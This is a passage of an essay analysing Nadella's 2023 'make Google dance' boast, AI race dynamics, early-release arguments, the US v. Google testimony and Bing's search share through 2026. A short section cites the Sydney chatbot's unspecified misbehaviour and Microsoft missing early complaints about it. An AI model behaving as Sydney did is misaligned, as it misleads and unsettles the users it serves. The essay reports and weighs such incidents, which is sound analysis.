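Google had 93 per cent of the world's searches, and in most industries a challenger to such a company would be good news, because competition lowers prices and improves products. In AI it was already having a similar effect. Zvi noted that OpenAI cut the price of using ChatGPT in other companies' software by 90 per cent within about three months of ChatGPT's release. On this view, Nadella was boasting about something competition authorities spend years trying to achieve.

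Competition serves buyers best when they can see a product's faults and go elsewhere. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to develop its Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision, a fault buyers couldn't see in the showroom. Courts and regulators could at least deal with the Pinto after the first deaths, and they will be able to do the same with most harm from chatbots, though they would not be able to after the disaster in Yudkowsky's second premise.

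Making companies pay for the harm they cause, the remedy an economist might suggest, would help. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team already counts a disaster as the worst possible outcome for itself, and the two teams in the example still end up with a 50 per cent risk of one. The argument for this remedy is therefore right about search engines but weak for anything that fits the model.

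### Releasing early

OpenAI gave its own argument for moving quickly in a February 2023 statement, which Zvi quoted at length. The company wrote that it had to learn by "deploying less powerful versions of the technology", so that humanity would not have only one chance to get it right. Sydney looks like a good example, since nobody was seriously hurt and Microsoft changed the product within days. It is much better to discover such behaviour in a search engine than in a system that runs a power grid.

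Zvi listed three drawbacks of early release. It speeds up the development of AGI and encourages a race between companies. It also teaches developers to rely on methods that work on weak systems but will mostly fail on strong ones, a point Piper also made with her example of the teenager. Finally, when a system does become dangerous, its makers may not notice at once, so they would still have only one chance to get it right, which early release was meant to avoid. He did not think ChatGPT or GPT-4 was near that point, but he doubted that a company whose business depended on frequent releases would find it easy to stop.

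People also learn nothing from an early release unless someone studies the results, and Microsoft appears to have missed the early complaints from India. A reader commenting on Zvi's earlier post about Sydney was annoyed that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had ever explained what went wrong, since Bing Chat would have been an excellent case study for researchers.

The argument for early release is still a good one, because most failures before the last one are survivable and instructive. Yudkowsky's second premise makes the argument easy to overlook. But it is an argument for small steps with time to learn between them. Nadella wanted to push a competitor into moving sooner, which shortens that time for both companies.

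### How much a boast can show

Executives boast at product launches, and their boasts are weak evidence of what their engineers do. That same week, Nadella told CBS that people should start by using AI only where they understood the work and could take over if something went wrong. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that the context in which people use AI should come "before we even talk about alignment and safety". Yudkowsky did not quote these comments, the safeguards Nadella had listed to Patel, or Nadella's compliments to Google.

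Suppose an executive who takes the danger seriously is half as likely to make such a boast as one who doesn't. Someone who gave even odds before the interview that Nadella took the danger seriously should then put the chance that he didn't at two in three. That is a real change, but it leaves considerable doubt. A much stronger conclusion would require believing that an executive who takes the danger seriously would hardly ever talk like this, and Nadella's other statements that week make that hard to believe.

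An executive's tone is poor evidence of how cautious a company is, so Nadella's cheerfulness can't prove that Microsoft was careless. Sam Altman had said in January that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us", and in Piper's article he called it "disappointing" that Google was accepting more risk in response to ChatGPT. Despite his solemn tone, OpenAI went on releasing models.

Yudkowsky was writing about how seriously people took the danger, and he never claimed to have inspected Microsoft's safety work. But seriousness would not reassure him if it had no effect on what a company did, so he too needs evidence of how companies act. The release of Bard over its reviewers' objections, the Indian test that Campbell described and Schillace's email are all better evidence than Nadella's boast. Schillace was writing to colleagues, not teasing a rival or playing to an audience.

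## How the boast has held up since 2023

Nadella was the first to play the boast down. On 2 October 2023, eight months after the interview, he testified in Washington for the US Justice Department, which had sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in search. Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google* quotes him attributing his early comments to the "exuberance of someone who has like 3 percent share" and thinks he might get 3.5. By Microsoft's own figures, half a percentage point of search share was worth about $1 billion a year in advertising. Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, recalled him "triumphantly crowing" in February.

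### The "vicious cycle"

The case was largely about defaults. Google pays Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine on iPhones. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Nadella called this a "simple oligopolistic arrangement" and said it worked because searching is a habit. In his view, people get up, brush their teeth and search on Google, and only a new default could change that.

The default brings Google more queries, and Nadella argued that more queries produce better results, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Search engines use people's clicks to learn which results they wanted. Better results keep people on Google, and the ads they see pay for the next deal with Apple. Bing has fewer queries to learn from and less money to offer Apple.

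Nadella told the court that AI might strengthen this cycle, which many people had expected it to break. A chatbot needs text to learn from, and publishers own much of the best text. GeekWire reported that he worried Google would use its search profits to buy exclusive rights to that text for training its models. Rivals would then build worse chatbots from worse material, and Apple would have one more reason to keep Google as the default. "The distribution advantage Google has today doesn't go away," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* (2023).

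The part about publishers is the weakest. Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world and could bid for the same articles, and a publisher can collect fees from several AI companies. The part about defaults is stronger, since Microsoft had no way to buy the years of queries that Bing never received.

In February Nadella presented Bing's small share to Patel as an advantage, without mentioning how hard it is to win new users. In October he described the small share as a trap. Both can be true, since a new user can be worth a lot to Microsoft and still be very hard to win.

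Microsoft stood to gain from the gloomier account. The Information pointed out that Nadella had a strong incentive to describe the situation in extreme terms, because the government wanted a ruling that would in effect void Google's deal with Apple and give Microsoft a chance to win Apple's business. Axios noted that his doubts about AI helping Bing strengthened the government's case. He had as much reason to sound pessimistic in court as to sound confident at a product launch, so neither statement is a neutral forecast. But he was under oath in October, and it can't have been pleasant to tell shareholders that Microsoft's expensive new technology might leave Bing worse off.

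Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals but let Google keep paying for default placement. One reason was that AI companies had become serious competitors to Google, which is nearly the opposite of what Nadella had said he feared.

### Bing's share of search

A report on the testimony by Naishadham (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*, carried a headline in which Nadella "admits even ChatGPT hasn't helped" Microsoft's share. The figures of StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic, roughly bear this out for the first year. BloggersPassion lists one StatCounter figure for Bing's worldwide share in each year:

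| Year | 2014 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's share | 3.63% | 2.44% | 2.88% | 3.03% | 3.43% | 4.01% | 4.43% |

The list doesn't give the month of each figure, so the 2023 figure could be from before or after the launch, but the 2022 figure is certainly from before it. Bing's share rose by about half a point between 2022 and 2024, to close to the 3.5 per cent that Nadella joked about in court. It was still lower than in 2014, when Bing had no chatbot.

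Bing did better after that, and by 2026 its share was about a point and a half higher than in 2022. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because its share was already rising slowly before the launch. If the share had kept growing at the average rate of 2019 to 2022, it would have reached about 3.5 per cent in 2026, so the earlier trend doesn't explain roughly one point of the gain. The chatbot is an obvious candidate, but so are Windows and the Edge browser, which send people to Bing by default, much as the iPhone sends them to Google.

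Google's share of the search market has fallen only slightly. MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* averages StatCounter's monthly figures, which puts Bing slightly higher, at 4.85 per cent for the first nine months of 2026, and Google at 90.42 per cent. Google's yearly average has stayed between 89.81 and 92.63 per cent since 2010, and was lowest in 2014, long before chatbots were an alternative to search. SearchLab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) puts Google's share at 91.05 per cent in October 2026.

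StatCounter, however, counts the clicks that search engines send to about 1.5 million websites that carry its tracking code, rather than searches, according to Search Endurance's *Search Engine Market Share For 2026*. If Bing's chatbot answers a question and the user never clicks a link, that search adds nothing to Bing's share. The same is true of Google, where 68 per cent of American searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, according to a SparkToro study that SearchLab cites. StatCounter therefore measures the traffic that Nadella told Patel a search engine owes to publishers, and it could easily miss a change in where people get their answers.

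The StatCounter figures also leave out ChatGPT and similar tools, as Search Engine Journal notes. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Someone who switches from Google to ChatGPT disappears from the data, and the search engines' shares barely change. So the figures can show that Microsoft's search engine took very little from Google's, but not how much Google lost to chatbots, including ChatGPT, which Microsoft had helped fund.

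### Pichai's replies

Pichai has had several chances to answer the dance remark. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 he told Bloomberg that Nadella had probably said it "so that you would ask me this question", and called it "all part of the game". His answer was good but slightly disingenuous, since Google had just rushed Bard out over its reviewers' objections.

Pichai was more dismissive in another Bloomberg interview in May 2024. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that one way to go wrong is by "listening to the noise out there and dancing to someone ...". A year later, an interviewer asked him about several rival chief executives, and he replied that "maybe only one of them has invited me to a dance", according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai takes subtle dig at Satya Nadella*.

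Pichai's most pointed reply came in December 2024 at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. When the interviewer raised Nadella's view that Google should have been the default winner in AI, Pichai said he would love to compare Microsoft's own models with Google's side by side at any time, and added that Microsoft was using someone else's. Microsoft had indeed made its 2023 challenge with a model that OpenAI built, while Google's own research laboratories could build a leading model.

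### Microsoft in 2026

By 2026 that dependence had become a serious problem. Kahn (2026) described Microsoft engineers arriving early one January morning because they were trying to catch up with competitors. The company had lost its early lead even in programming, where its code-suggesting assistant, GitHub Copilot, had been one of the first successful products built on a large language model. Cursor, a program from a start-up, overtook Copilot, and then Anthropic's Claude Code overtook Cursor.

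Nadella was frank about this in a podcast interview, which Constantin (2026) reported in November in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*. He said Microsoft had matched Cursor's main feature, but Anthropic's model then made programmers switch from the editor to the command line, where they just typed instructions. Within about six months the traditional editor "kind of faded away". He advised against being in love with what you have built.

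In December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None of Microsoft's own models was among them, though the company had seven new ones and still had access to OpenAI's technology. Both the new models and the access came up in June in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*.

Nadella's public arguments changed with Microsoft's position. In June he compared the spread of AI to the early years of globalisation and warned that it could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026) took the warning to be about OpenAI and Anthropic. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized*, quotes his phrase about a few firms "eating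 up the economy". The worry is reasonable, but in 2023 the dominant company was Google and Nadella's remedy was more competition from Microsoft. By 2026 he was worried about OpenAI, which Microsoft had funded to provide that competition.

In October Nadella told Reed Albergotti of Semafor that AI was "not an industry where your initial success means anything". In the same interview, summarised by Neely (2026) in *The case for coming second (Semafor)*, he called the leading laboratories "magical businesses" but said that AI had so far brought only gradual change outside software development. He wanted Microsoft to build a product that could run other companies' models rather than compete with the laboratories on their own terms. If rivals keep matching each other's models, the models become interchangeable, and most of the money goes to companies that, like Microsoft, already have plenty of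 customers and their data.

Neely objects that one laboratory might pull far ahead, and companies that depend on other people's models would then have little bargaining power. Neely also objects that Nadella was describing the strategy Microsoft already had, at a time when investors valued the company at nearly $4 trillion.

Events since 2023 mostly support Nadella's view of early success. Microsoft was early with both Bing Chat and Copilot but didn't lead for long with either, while Google recovered from Bard's embarrassing start. OpenAI is an exception, since it was first with ChatGPT and is still near the front. If Nadella is right, Schillace was wrong to write in March 2023 that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and the risks Microsoft took that spring gained it only a temporary advantage.

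Nadella argued in his 6 December essay, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, that today's models are already good enough for much office work. Constantin (2026) explains in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* that Nadella borrowed the reasoning from the economist George Stigler, who showed in 1961 that each extra search for information brings a smaller return. A sensible buyer therefore stops when the next search would cost more than it is likely to gain. Nadella thinks companies should buy intelligence the same way. One of his examples is a small, fast classifier that decides whether a task needs a large model, which resembles how Microsoft planned to save money on simple Bing queries in 2023.

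Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found the argument strong but convenient for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. That seems fair, since most office work doesn't need the best model in the world and a company without one benefits from saying so.

### A faster contest

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has questioned whether AI companies are in a race. He told the Moonshots Podcast in December 2025 that the word was "not quite the right metaphor", because a race has a finish line and one side's gain is the other's loss, while scientific knowledge spreads everywhere at once. Scott Alexander had made much the same argument about electricity. But Suleyman also said, "We're all going as fast as we possibly can." People who worry about a race dynamic worry mainly about that speed, and companies can cut corners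 to keep up with each other even if no one wins.

Spending gives some idea of how fast the companies are moving. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year (Arshad, 2026, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template*), more than ten times its yearly search revenue when it launched the new Bing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, one of Nadella's interviewers put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the coming year at $500 billion. Nadella replied that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution but was still in its "early innings".

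Nadella got the contest he had asked for, and Bing gained 1.5 percentage points of search share. But the contest went badly for some of the people who wanted it. Google competed well enough that Altman declared his own code red in late 2025, and Anthropic, which Nadella didn't mention to Patel, beat Microsoft in the market for programming tools.

Nadella also talks differently about speed now. In September 2026 he supported deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Nadella also called for wider access to the technology. In October he said he had been wrong to think that alignment would come with scale.

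In his December essay, he called the argument about pacing "the right debate to have" and welcomed the accord on AI that six companies had signed with the White House in September. Microsoft had not signed it and would lose less from a slowdown than the companies ahead of it, so he gives up fairly little by supporting the idea. His admission about alignment is harder to explain by self-interest, and it went further than anything he told Patel.
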